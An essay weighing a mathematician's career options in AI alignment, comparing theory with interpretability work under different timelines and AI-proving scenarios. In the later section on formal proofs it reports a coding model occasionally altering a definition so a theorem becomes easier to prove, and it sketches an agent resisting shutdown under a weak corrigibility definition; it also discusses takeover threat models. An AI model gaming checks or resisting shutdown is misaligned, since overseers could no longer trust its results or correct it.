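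Researchers are also reluctant to move. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied grants that the US National Institutes of Health reserved for particular topics, comparing the wording of each call for applications with the abstracts of scientists' earlier papers and looking at who applied. According to the working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), persuading a scientist to move by one standard deviation took four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

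One standard deviation is a small move. In Myers's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a close next project, and testing a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away. Familiarity mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's summary, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

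Most of this $1 million would not apply to a mathematician. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and an established scientist may have a laboratory full of equipment for one kind of experiment. A grant also pays for staff and materials, so the $1 million isn't what a scientist would demand in salary. Myers's estimate combines the difficulty of new work with a preference for familiar work. The preference matters mainly to a funder trying to persuade someone to change fields, and the postdoc has already decided to leave probability theory. The difficulty would still slow the postdoc down.

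All four jobs would require the postdoc to leave their current work, so the choice depends only on how much harder some switches are than others. Agent foundations looks closest to the postdoc's training because it uses definitions and proofs. But yams and colleagues found that Connectors often need a long time before they produce anything useful. They have to learn several competing ways of thinking about the problem and test their own ideas in regular discussions with experts. An Iterator hired from outside AI safety can need six months or more of extra training, which is probably less than a newcomer to theory needs.

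Suppose the postdoc would need six months to become productive in interpretability and two years in theory. Over ten years, that leaves 9.5 productive years in interpretability or 8 in theory, which raises theory's break-even from 7 percent to 8 percent. Over three years, it leaves 2.5 productive years in interpretability or 1 in theory, and the break-even rises to 16 percent. The postdoc could shorten the two years by starting with a well-defined problem like Levine's and learning the rest along the way.

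### Careers that crossed between fields

Christiano has probably moved between these fields more than anyone else. He trained in theoretical computer science at Berkeley and worked with MIRI on logic, including the proofs about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. He then helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI. In a 2017 paper, he and his colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short video clips, trained a model to predict their preferences, and used its predictions as the reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Companies later used this basic method to train chatbots.

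In 2021 Christiano left OpenAI and founded ARC to work on theory again. ARC also started an evaluations project led by Beth Barnes, which became METR in 2023. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. His career shows that a theorist can do important experimental work and then return to theory. But he helped establish several of the places where he worked, and someone joining an existing team has less freedom to choose problems that suit their skills.

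Hubinger's move involved a smaller change of subject. He worked at MIRI after leading the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization, then joined Anthropic in 2023 and led the experiments on models with hidden behaviour, which studied the same question with a different method. He worked with dozens of co-authors, including experienced machine learning researchers, so he did not need to master every technique himself. The 2019 paper contains almost no mathematics, though, so his career is better evidence about moving from conceptual work to experiments than about retraining as a mathematician.

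Thomas Kwa's case is closer to the postdoc's. In 2024 Kwa and two colleagues published a theoretical paper about models trained on an imperfect reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. They proved that if very large reward errors are common enough, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no penalty and without becoming any more useful. The proof depends on the tails of probability distributions. In 2025 Kwa was the lead author of METR's paper on time horizons, which needed statistical judgement as well as engineering. A probability theorist could plausibly make the same move.

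None of these people moved into ordinary policy work. Christiano's government post was technical, so the postdoc can learn little from his career about drafting legislation or negotiating with ministries.

All three are also well known because their work succeeded. If 30 theorists tried experimental work and three became prominent, readers would hear about the same three whether the other 27 did solid work or gave up. People who tried to move and then returned to a university or left research rarely write about it. Someone who succeeds in two fields may also be unusually able, and the postdoc might have neither Christiano's ability nor his early start. The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman also moved into safety work, but he is a single case and was already distinguished.

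A better test would follow everyone who left a particular group at a particular time, whatever they did next. MIRI's agent foundations team is one candidate, although it had only ten people and they left when the field had few theory jobs. It would also be useful to compare applicants who narrowly got a place on a training programme with those who narrowly missed one, because the two groups should be similar in ability.

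### Which direction is easier?

Moving from theory to experiments is probably easier than moving the other way, mainly because more employers will hire and train the person. Interpretability has over a hundred specialists and many projects that a newcomer can finish in weeks. Agent foundations has few experienced people to learn from, and newcomers need their guidance for longer.

An experimenter who wants to do theory may also lack the mathematics. John Wentworth has argued that the hard problems of alignment need someone at the level of a physics postdoc. An engineer without that background might need several years of study, while a mathematician can start running small experiments after learning some programming and machine learning. yams and colleagues found that experienced Iterators often do well in roles meant for Connectors. Those roles involve choosing research directions, which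 people can learn from running experiments, but running experiments doesn't teach them to prove new theorems about agents.

The engineering is still a serious obstacle. The large AI companies set a very high standard for programming, and yams and colleagues warn that many developers would struggle in codebases as large as theirs. AI coding tools had not solved this problem when MATS Research conducted its interviews. Senior engineers noticed and corrected the tools' badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted it and had to rewrite it later. The tools have improved since then, so a theorist may now need less programming skill, but would still have to recognize when an experiment had given a meaningless result.

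Before 1992, mathematicians took 2.2 or 2.3 years to produce a first paper in a new group of subjects, whichever direction they moved. This suggests that the imbalance in alignment comes from the number of mentors and how much programming or mathematics a person already knows, and could change if those did. For example, a well-funded theory institute with twenty senior researchers would make theory much easier to enter.

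Returning to theory seems possible. Christiano did so, as did Jacob Hilton, who completed a doctorate in set theory, worked on language models at OpenAI and later joined ARC. Mathematicians often move back and forth. Before 1992, switching from one group of subjects to the other added only three or four months to the average gap between their papers, although a first move took much longer. A theorist who already knows both fields can probably switch between them without losing much time.

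Many biomedical researchers drawn to a new topic by a grant also returned to their main interests when the grant ended, according to a report by ACSH, a science advocacy group, on an early version of Myers's paper. This is a second-hand account of a different science, but it suggests that researchers can spend a few years on another subject without losing interest in their original one.

A theorist who leaves agent foundations may find it harder to get a job there again than to recover the skills. The specialist groups have only eight people, so there could be no vacancy, and the theorist may have become used to a company salary. Someone who leaves interpretability for theory has less reason to worry about vacancies, but will have to catch up with new methods and show that they can still run experiments. The postdoc could keep both routes open by spending a few weeks each year on a project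 in the other field.

Motivation can outweigh these differences. Suppose the postdoc finds evaluations dull and would get half as much done there as in theory. The break-even against evaluations falls from 8 percent to 4 percent. If instead they would enjoy theory less and have an even chance of giving up before producing anything, the expected value of theory halves, and the break-even against interpretability rises from 7 to 13 percent. Because theory takes longer to learn, leaving early wastes more training time.

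Some employers told MATS Research that they would like to assess candidates through four-week trials. The postdoc could use one to find out whether they enjoy writing experiments and reading logs. A month would be too short to test their interest in theory, so their doctorate is probably better evidence. If they were still eager to work on a problem after several months without progress, they have already experienced something close to the theory job.

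## How do timelines and takeoff speed change the comparison?

Theory requires long preparation and the research is slow to produce useful results, which are both bigger disadvantages if timelines are short. An experiment on a current model can, within months, change how a company tests its next one, and if AI improves gradually, researchers can repeat the experiment on each new model. A theory of agents may have no practical use until most of it is finished, and theorists often can't start on one part until they have settled the one before it.

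The comparison depends on two forecasts. Timelines are estimates of how long until AI is so powerful that alignment has to work. Takeoff speed is how fast AI then goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People often confuse the two, but AI that powerful could arrive late and then improve quickly, or arrive next year and improve slowly.

### Work that extra people can't speed up

Serial time is the time a research programme needs because its steps depend on each other. One alignment researcher illustrates it with a toy model in which aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 researcher-years. 900 of those years divide into separate five-year projects, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take one person 25 years, and even 400 people couldn't finish them faster than four could. If advanced AI is 26 years away and something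 brings it forward by two years, only 24 years remain for the 25-year lines of work, so alignment fails even if the same event completed all 900 years of the parallel work.

The researcher expects experiments to be mostly parallel, because many people can observe many systems at once. Conceptual work is more serial. In the worst case, a field needs a new generation who grew up with half-right concepts and can see past them, as the researcher thinks happened in quantum physics. The 25-year figure is invented, though. Logical induction took about three years, but it supplied only part of what a theory of agents would need.

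The toy model supports starting a line of research early, but not adding people to it. If each of the four lines already has a researcher, a fifth person adds nothing. The postdoc would be most valuable on a line that nobody has started, or on one that would stop if its only researcher left.

Starting early also has a drawback, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). People who work on a distant threat may choose the wrong threat or approach, or do something that others would have done anyway with better tools. Ord thought this could plausibly reduce the value of specific research to less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. Work that corrects a field's direction, builds lasting skills or attracts more people is worth more when it comes early. Ord's reasons to start early also included serial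 depth, but he was least certain of that one because the examples in the business literature ran to a couple of years at most.

Agent foundations doesn't fit this scheme neatly. It is specialized research, so nearsightedness counts against doing it early, but it may also need more serial time than anything else in alignment. When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and nobody knew what kind of system it would be. Theorists can now study systems that may resemble the ones that matter, which makes it easier to choose the right problem, but they also have twelve fewer years to solve it.

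### A ten-year programme under three deadlines

Suppose the agent foundations group has a programme that needs ten years of serial time and is worth nothing to developers until it is complete. The postdoc would spend ten years on it, or stop at the deadline if that came first. With 8 theorists and the illustrative weights of 20 and 100, each year of theory work adds 2.5 if the programme finishes in time. Each year of interpretability work adds 0.82, and developers can use the results straight away.

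| Time until alignment has to work | Value of choosing theory | Value of choosing interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 25 | 8.2 |
| 25 years | 25 | 8.2 |
| Equal chance of each | 16.7 | 6.3 |

Theory is well ahead on the even mix, partly because a three-year deadline also removes most of the value of the postdoc's interpretability work. The break-even weight for theory rises only from 7 to 8 percent.

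The programme finishes in two of the three cases, so it is worth 16.7 on average. Someone who planned only for the average of the 3, 10 and 25-year deadlines, almost 13 years, would overestimate its value at 25, because the programme would finish within that time.

The ten-year row overstates theory's value because the programme finishes on the day of the deadline, leaving developers no time to apply it. If ten years is too short for theory to help, theory's average falls to 8.3 and its break-even rises to 15 percent. The number of theorists matters more. With 30, theory averages only 4.4 even if it succeeds in the ten-year case, and interpretability is the better choice.

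The postdoc may also think the three-year deadline is more likely than the other two. Interpretability moves ahead once that deadline has a probability of about 87 percent, assuming 8 theorists and the remaining probability split evenly between the other two deadlines. If ten years is too early for the programme, interpretability moves ahead at about 64 percent.

A defender of theory could object to the zero in the first row, since unfinished theory can still guide later work. Three years of theory would be worth 7.5 if all of it were usable, so it would match interpretability's 2.5 if a third of it were. That seems optimistic, because so far mostly other theorists have used agent foundations results. But future users may include AI systems that do alignment research. In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Cotton-Barratt calls experiments the most obvious fit for the AI abilities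 now appearing, and treats conceptual work, including deciding what to measure, as a separate task. Half-finished concepts might therefore be more useful to these systems than more experiments, which they could have run themselves.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

The forecasts from 2026 cover all three deadlines. Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) also quotes a warning of meaningful risk within six to twelve months. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published days later, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

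The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a similar view the same month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI.

A larger panel gave much later dates in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about an AI system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with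 a 25 percent chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, was 2047.

These forecasts concern different events. AI could take over research at an AI company years before it outperforms nearly all lawyers, accountants and managers, and the company would need its AI to be aligned by the earlier date. Ord's own forecast, in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), is closer to what the postdoc needs. It estimates when AI will have doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress and will be able to take over the world if misaligned. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

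A ten-year programme that starts in January 2027 ends in December 2036. On the expert panel's figures, it has more than an 80 percent chance of finishing before the panel's milestone. On Ord's figures, its chance of finishing in time is a little over half. If Lifland and colleagues are right, it has almost no chance of finishing in time without a slowdown.

The panel's dates are probably somewhat late. The survey closed in May, six months before METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The panel was already underestimating progress in software. The median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model that reached 3.1 hours.

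However, the shorter forecasts are unstable. Less than three months before Lifland's group updated its forecasts, its most aggressive forecaster had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and less than a 4 percent chance of AI speeding up progress by as much as METR's figures implied in November. According to *a visualization of changing agi timelines 2023 2026*, forecasters generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. A theorist who changed fields at each turn would have moved twice in about three years, too often to finish a ten-year project.

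Ord recommends planning for the whole range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes about five years to have an effect keeps 80 percent of its expected value. He had previously thought it was too late to write another book. Ord lists foundational research among the other kinds of work that are slow to produce results. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for timelines.

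That reasoning is less comforting to someone who accepts Christiano's odds, but it also applies to the field as a whole. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that people should specialize, some preparing for early arrival and others for late. Early arrival deserves extra effort because society is least prepared for it. But only about 12 of 604 technical staff work on theory, so most of the field is already doing work that could produce useful results early. If the postdoc thinks there is a 30 percent chance of having more than ten years, 2 percent of the staff seems a small share for work that would mainly help in that case, even though some of the other staff's work would help then too.

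### Does a fast takeoff favour theory?

In a slow takeoff, researchers can find a failure in a system too weak to do lasting harm, fix it, and test the fix on the next system. In a fast takeoff, the last system they studied carefully may be very different from the one that has to be safe. Theory looks more attractive in that case because it doesn't depend on trial and error, but someone still has to finish it and persuade developers to use it in time.

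*Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, an organization that mainly supports basic alignment research. In the comments, the funder argued that some of this research had a low chance of succeeding but might be critical if AI's abilities jumped suddenly, or if artificial general intelligence (AGI) took longer to arrive than the funder expected.

One commenter doubted that developers would use theory designed for a fast takeoff. The commenter argued that a slow takeoff would make alignment much easier, so all the prominent approaches rely on one. Even if theorists found a method suited to a fast takeoff, developers would probably go ahead with the much easier methods, which would probably work in a slow takeoff but would fail in a fast one. The commenter saw two possible exceptions and thought both unlikely. Somebody might produce evidence of a coming fast takeoff strong enough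 to make companies stop or change plans, or theorists might find a method so good that companies would choose it even in a slow takeoff.

The funder replied that takeoff speed affected the decision less than the time until AGI. Agent foundations seemed most useful in two scenarios. In the first, AI progress would stall for years. In the second, developers would build AI systems aligned well enough to do research, and governments would then ban superintelligence while those systems worked on the harder problem. People who understood agent foundations could then check the systems' work. The commenter found this the most persuasive argument for the field, but insisted that getting a weak AGI to solve alignment won't work if takeoff is fast. The field's value also depends on whether the remaining work needs new concepts or mostly labour with existing ones, and on how quickly people lose the ability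 to judge concepts more advanced than their own.

Neither of them made a strong case for theory in a fast takeoff. The funder was unsure what research would help most, and suggested that methods that can be proven to work in advance might be crucial, or that people should do the same work faster. So expecting a fast takeoff isn't enough reason for the postdoc to choose theory. They would also need to expect that there will be enough time to develop the theory beforehand, and that developers will be willing to pay for a safer design.

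The alignment tax is the extra time, money or computing power it takes to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one. Most companies might accept 1 percent more training time, but few would accept a hundred times the computing power and three more years of testing. If agent foundations leads only to a method with a high alignment tax, it is almost useless in a slow takeoff with many competing developers. In a fast takeoff it might help, but only if a careful developer was far enough ahead to use the method. Nobody has shown that the tax would be high, however, and theorists in the field probably hope for a lower one.

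A slow takeoff may not be safe for experimenters either, because it can still end in a step that nobody can correct. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover: AI systems make the important decisions, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Until that point, people can switch off a system that misbehaves. Experimenters can test whether a system behaves well when it has no chance of taking over, but they can't safely test how it would behave once it could. A theory that predicted when good behaviour in the first case carries over to the second would be valuable however gradually AI had improved, but none exists yet. If the last step is small, a long series of successful tests might be enough without one.

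Theory can outlast a change in AI methods, which matters more to people who expect such a change. In *My AGI safety research* (December 2026), Steven Byrnes is still preparing for a learning algorithm that is like the one in the human cortex and more powerful than language models.

### Waiting for a slowdown

Governments or companies could move the deadline. Ord thinks that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because increasingly capable systems would make the danger visible to both. He prefers a moratorium, which stays in force until society decides to lift it, to a pause that ends automatically. Verification looks hard, but he notes that Cold War rivals found a simple way to prove they had destroyed bombers, by sawing them in half where the other side's spy planes could see. Christiano is less hopeful about the near future. He expects AI itself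 to accelerate progress, Nichols (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*.

The sceptical commenter on the PIBBSS grant concluded from this uncertainty that people should put off work that is slow to produce results until they know there will be time for it. In the example with three deadlines, the postdoc could do interpretability for three years, then turn to theory if AI hadn't arrived. Compared with starting theory now, this gains 2.5 under each of the three-year and ten-year deadlines, but loses the 25 under the ten-year deadline because the programme would finish in year 13. Under the 25-year deadline, it only changes the order of the work, assuming the postdoc would have done some interpretability later anyway. On average, waiting gains 1.6 and loses 8.3. But if ten years was never enough for the programme, waiting still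 gains 1.6 and loses nothing.

Because some theory work must be done in sequence, waiting to start it does more harm if a slowdown is short. A ten-year programme that started in 2027 could finish by the end of a five-year moratorium that began in 2032, but one that started when governments signed the agreement could not.

The postdoc could also try to make a slowdown more likely. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or a much slower pace within 6 to 12 months. He recommends that technical people outside the AI companies measure AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies divide their computing power, and that they investigate incidents and signs of misalignment. He still wants some people to work on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives soon. On this view, the evaluations job ranks first,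 or the governance job if it involves verification. A year in either job would delay the theory programme by a year, which matters only if the deadline falls between the original and delayed finishing dates.

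## Does AI that proves theorems make a human theorist more or less valuable?

The example of a ten-year programme assumed that theorists will keep working at their present speed, which is doubtful now that AI can prove very hard theorems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's Claude models, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) examined the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often and counted 32 that had been resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

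On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63 percent of these results as complete solutions. They put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them makes the cost per result about 11 times as high, or $1,100 to $11,000. The upper end is only about two months of a postdoc's pay.

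### How much faster could a theorist work?

A theorist has to choose a problem, formalize it by turning a vague worry into definitions and a precise statement, and then prove the statement. Suppose a result takes 100 days, with 15 for choosing, 25 for formalizing and 60 for proving. If AI cuts the proving time to zero, each result takes 40 days, so the theorist can produce results 2.5 times as fast. Better AI provers can't increase that rate further, because all the theorist's time now goes to choosing and formalizing.

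Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If proving takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, output rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). When p is 0.6, proving ten times faster multiplies output by 2.2, close to the maximum of 2.5. Checking reduces the gain. If a project would take 100 days without AI, and the theorist needs ten days to make sure that the AI proved the right statement, even instant proofs only double output.

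For agent foundations, 60 percent is probably too high. Logical induction took about 38 months, and only the last six were spent tidying the theory after the main insight. An AI that did those six months of work instantly would have made the project 1.2 times as fast. It might also have saved the six months of failed attempts at an algorithm for statements that look random, since that problem was already fairly precise. Saving all 12 months would have made the project about 1.5 times as fast.

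Even a gain of that size matters when there is a deadline. A ten-year programme would take about seven years at 1.5 times the speed, or four years at 2.5 times. Either way, it would finish early enough for developers to apply the results before a ten-year deadline, but too late for a three-year one.

### The case that AI replaces theorists

Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, gives an ironic recipe for the new style of research, in which the researcher finds a problem that a respected mathematician thought worth writing down, gives a model the link and a few words of encouragement, and waits an hour or two. Anderson is a professor of mathematics, but someone with much less training could follow the recipe.

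If AI theorem proving worked for alignment, the postdoc would be easier to replace. In the earlier example, the postdoc's net contribution fell from 2.5 to 0.5 because the runner-up was 80 percent as good at theory. If both could get any proof they needed from a model, the runner-up might be 95 percent as good, and the postdoc's net contribution would be only about 0.13.

AI is most likely to take over the well-defined tasks that suit a newcomer. One problem in Levine's survey concerns a small neural network that learns clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after a limit. The network can do this with wave patterns that a researcher can read from its weights. Levine asks whether every exact solution that is simplest by singular learning theory's measure must use such patterns. The first interesting case is a five-number clock and a network with nine neurons, and Levine suggests that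 computer algebra might find a counterexample. The postdoc should try a current model on a problem like this before spending months on it.

AI can also write the problems. In July 2026 Levine had Anthropic's Claude Fable draft about 200 pages of problems overnight, then used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether each was open, precisely stated and plausibly relevant to safety. Those that passed became the starting list for Math for AI Safety, a public collection that invites mathematicians to submit solutions and new problems. A theorist who hoped to specialize in writing problems and leave the proofs to AI would therefore already be competing with AI.

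### The case that AI multiplies what some theorists can do

Producing problems is much easier than producing good ones. Tao (2026), a Fields medallist, compares mathematics to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of π, but nobody would learn anything from the answer. Tao worries that AI is using up the fruitful problems faster than people can replace them. In alignment, a good problem also has to help make AI safe, and a language model made the first judgement of whether the problems in Levine's collection would do so. The collection is too new for anyone to know whether solving them will help.

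Much of agent foundations isn't yet at the stage where anyone could ask for a proof. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter called many of the problems "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable", and a working mathematician agreed. The commenter's example of an ill-defined problem was the counterlogical, which asks what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An agent might need to ask this when it considers an action that, given its own code, it provably won't take. But there is no situation in which 1 + 1 = 3 for mathematicians to study, so they first need a philosophical argument about which properties a sensible answer should have.

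As an example of problems that are too hard, the commenter pointed to computability theory, the study of what programs can and can't do. Programs are so varied that few general statements about them have proofs, and researchers in that field make progress by keeping to areas with enough structure. Work on tiling agents can't always keep to such areas, because it involves proofs about arbitrary programs. Better AI provers might make more problems tractable, but they can't prove a statement that has no proof.

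*Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a mathematician's funding proposal, similarly argues that the field needs good definitions and conjectures more than proofs, and that nobody has a satisfactory mathematical definition of a safe AI system. The mathematician proposed to write definitions and conjectures by hand in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and to leave most of the proving to AI. If current models can't settle a good conjecture, a stronger one could do so later.

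Some of Levine's problems start with a missing definition. The local learning coefficient, for example, is defined only at points where no small change to the network reduces its error. Training often stalls at points where some small change still would, and Levine asks for the right version of the coefficient there before asking for a theorem about it. A model could suggest ten versions in a minute, but someone would still have to decide which of them are useful for understanding training.

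Training a model to judge whether a definition captures what people mean by an agent is probably harder than training it to prove theorems. Levine notes that developers improve models at mathematics and coding by rewarding them for answers that a computer can verify. A computer can verify a proof but not this kind of judgement.

A model can still achieve a lot by reusing existing ideas. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognized a favourite trick in two of OpenAI's October solutions, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer had used the trick in unexpected places before, but he thought these two problems were as far apart as they could be and called the solutions deeply creative. If agent foundations mainly lacks an idea that already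 exists in another branch of mathematics, a model may find it before any theorist does, but skill at reusing ideas will help much less if the field needs concepts that nobody has yet.

Formalizing also depends partly on proving. Anderson describes how mathematicians used to find the right definitions by working through examples, guessing at intermediate results, and learning from failed proofs why the guesses were wrong. A theorist who receives only finished proofs loses that information. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of OpenAI's 372 results came with a summary of the model's attempts. But theorists who run the model themselves can ask why each attempt failed. A bad definition that takes a week to refute by hand might then take an hour, which would speed up formalizing as well and raise the limit of 2.5.

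The evidence suggests that, for now, AI makes theorists more valuable, but only those who are good at finding and stating problems. This fits employers' forecast that Connectors will become more valuable. The postdoc's papers in probability theory are decent evidence of this ability if the postdoc found the problems, but if a supervisor supplied them, the papers are evidence of skill at proving theorems, which AI has made less scarce.

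### What theorists report from using the models

Few agent foundations researchers have published accounts of working with AI, and the accounts go out of date quickly. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion from March 2026, one researcher found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had "mediocre taste" but ran simple tests well. The researcher otherwise used AI mostly as a better search engine. The discussion predates the models that produced the year's main mathematical results.

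Levine's audit in July gave a more impressive result. While checking one of the generated problems, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of a theorem by Andrew Critch. The theorem underlies the result that programs can cooperate even if they search only for proofs of limited length. The model proposed a repair, Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and another group has proved a version in Lean. The error had stood since 2019 in a field with very few people to check each other's work. Reliable checking could therefore be worth more in agent foundations than in a large branch of mathematics, where more readers might have noticed the error.

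The largest speed-up comes from physics. In *Vibe physics*, an article on Anthropic's website, Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Claude through a calculation and finishing a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. That is 26 times faster, which is possible only if the work the AI couldn't speed up normally takes less than 4 percent of the time. This may be true of a long calculation with a clear goal, and a physicist's usual year also includes plenty of other work. It can't be true of a project like logical induction, where finding the right question took most of the time.

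Pixton (2026), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, reports in *LLMs in math 2026* that AI was most useful for coding examples too messy to work out by hand. It had become a net help to Pixton's understanding of mathematics only that year, and the help was still small. Deconfusion researchers are mainly trying to produce understanding. According to Alex Altair, who founded Dovetail Research, researchers in agent foundations already have enough information about agents but don't yet understand it. Altair argues in *Agent foundations* that the answers follow from what people already know, much as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms. If so, an AI wouldn't need a laboratory to find the answers, but nobody could check them by experiment either.

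Checking that a formal proof proves the intended result is already a problem. The mathematician who wanted to formalize safety research had seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Lean accepts such a proof because it is correct for the changed definition. Levine describes a similar failure in an imaginary tool that gives a valid proof of a weaker inequality than the user wanted. When Leech and colleagues wrote in October, 42 percent of OpenAI's results had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

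Many experts can compare a formal statement of a famous conjecture with the original, but a new definition in alignment has no original to compare it with. Suppose a model proves that an agent is corrigible, using a definition that only requires the agent to accept shutdown when it expects to gain nothing by staying on. The proof could be correct even if the agent resists shutdown whenever it expects to gain by staying on, which is when corrigibility matters. Someone has to notice this flaw in the definition, and that takes mathematical training even if writing the proof no longer does.

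### What if AI automates experiments too?

AI could lower the value of the postdoc's other options too. The people interviewed for Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) expect AI agents to propose hypotheses and design experiments, and the article identifies validating the results as the biggest problem. Interpretability suits such agents well because an experiment can check an explanation. Tigges and colleagues already use agents this way.

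Under the break-even formula, the postdoc's contribution stays the same if AI makes everyone in the field equally more productive. The postdoc would produce 2.5 times as much, but so would the eight people already there, and with logarithmic returns each unit of work would be worth 2.5 times less. The postdoc's contribution would grow only if they used AI better than their colleagues. The result changes somewhat when past work is counted. If theorists have already done 180 researcher-years of work and 12 of them continue for another ten years, the speed-up makes the postdoc's decade of work worth about 1.6 times as much.

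AI that works without people has a different effect, because it adds workers to the field. The table shows the effect if AI does the work of four extra people for each person in a field, using the same illustrative weights as before, 20 for theory and 100 for interpretability.

| Where AI adds workers | Postdoc adds in theory | Postdoc adds in interpretability | Break-even weight for theory |
|---|---|---|---|
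| Neither field | 2.5 | 0.82 | 7% |
| Theory only | 0.5 | 0.82 | 33% |
| Interpretability only | 2.5 | 0.16 | 1% |
| Both fields | 0.5 | 0.16 | 7% |

If AI automates theory and interpretability equally, the value of theory and the opportunity cost of choosing it both fall to a fifth of what they were, which leaves the comparison unchanged. The comparison therefore depends on which field AI automates faster. AI has automated proofs first, but they are a small part of agent foundations. Running experiments is a large part of interpretability, and the results are easier to check than definitions. Automation probably lowers the value of interpretability work more than that of conceptual theory. It lowers the value of proving other people's conjectures more than either.

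Computing power limits how much AI can speed up experimental work, since an agent can write an experiment in minutes but may have to wait days for a network to train. People who work on evaluations and governance also have some protection from automation. A regulator has good reason not to let a model design its own safety tests, and officials negotiating a treaty will want advice from people they can hold responsible.

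### Where the mathematicians are going

AI's success is also changing how many theorists are available. The opening post of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes colleagues who fear for their jobs and senior researchers who are leaving for AI companies. It says that people who did not believe explanations of the risk from AI a year earlier now also ask what they should do. In the author's view, some who have led research groups for decades are joining OpenAI without having spent even five minutes considering the risk to humanity. This is one mathematician's impression and not a count. However, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites a similar argument by the mathematician Xiaoyu He, who calls universities one of the main sources of staff for AI companies and notes that better AI mathematics has helped to speed up AI research.

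Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, also went to OpenAI, but to work on safety. Joining an AI company can therefore increase or reduce the supply of alignment researchers, depending on the job.

If many mathematicians turned to theory, each would add less. Another 22 would bring agent foundations from 8 people to 30, a size at which the illustrative weights favour interpretability. Such growth would take time, because the field has few people to guide newcomers. But new groups are opening. *Announcing AIXI Labs* introduces a group that studies the AIXI model of a perfect agent and was already working with four fellows on agent foundations and the theory of reinforcement learning. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute is another new place for mathematicians to work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, links to a new course on alignment theory at the University of Texas at Austin,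 which may bring in students who would otherwise have taken years to discover the subject.

Some participants in the discussion doubted that more mathematicians would help. In the early 2010s, MIRI tried to attract them with small, self-contained problems, but when one commenter asked whether this had ever worked, nobody gave a clear example. Another argued that people who join late tend to understand the strategic situation less well than early arrivals and can easily make it worse. A third guessed that even three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades wouldn't come close to solving the problem. Several would rather have mathematicians work on stopping the development of superintelligence or on enhancing human intelligence.

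The post had a more modest aim, to persuade mathematicians not to join AI companies before hearing the arguments. Recruiting them for alignment would be a bonus. In private conversations, its author had convinced about 20 people that the chance of an AI catastrophe was above 5 percent, but expected the method to work less well on strangers because it relied on trust.

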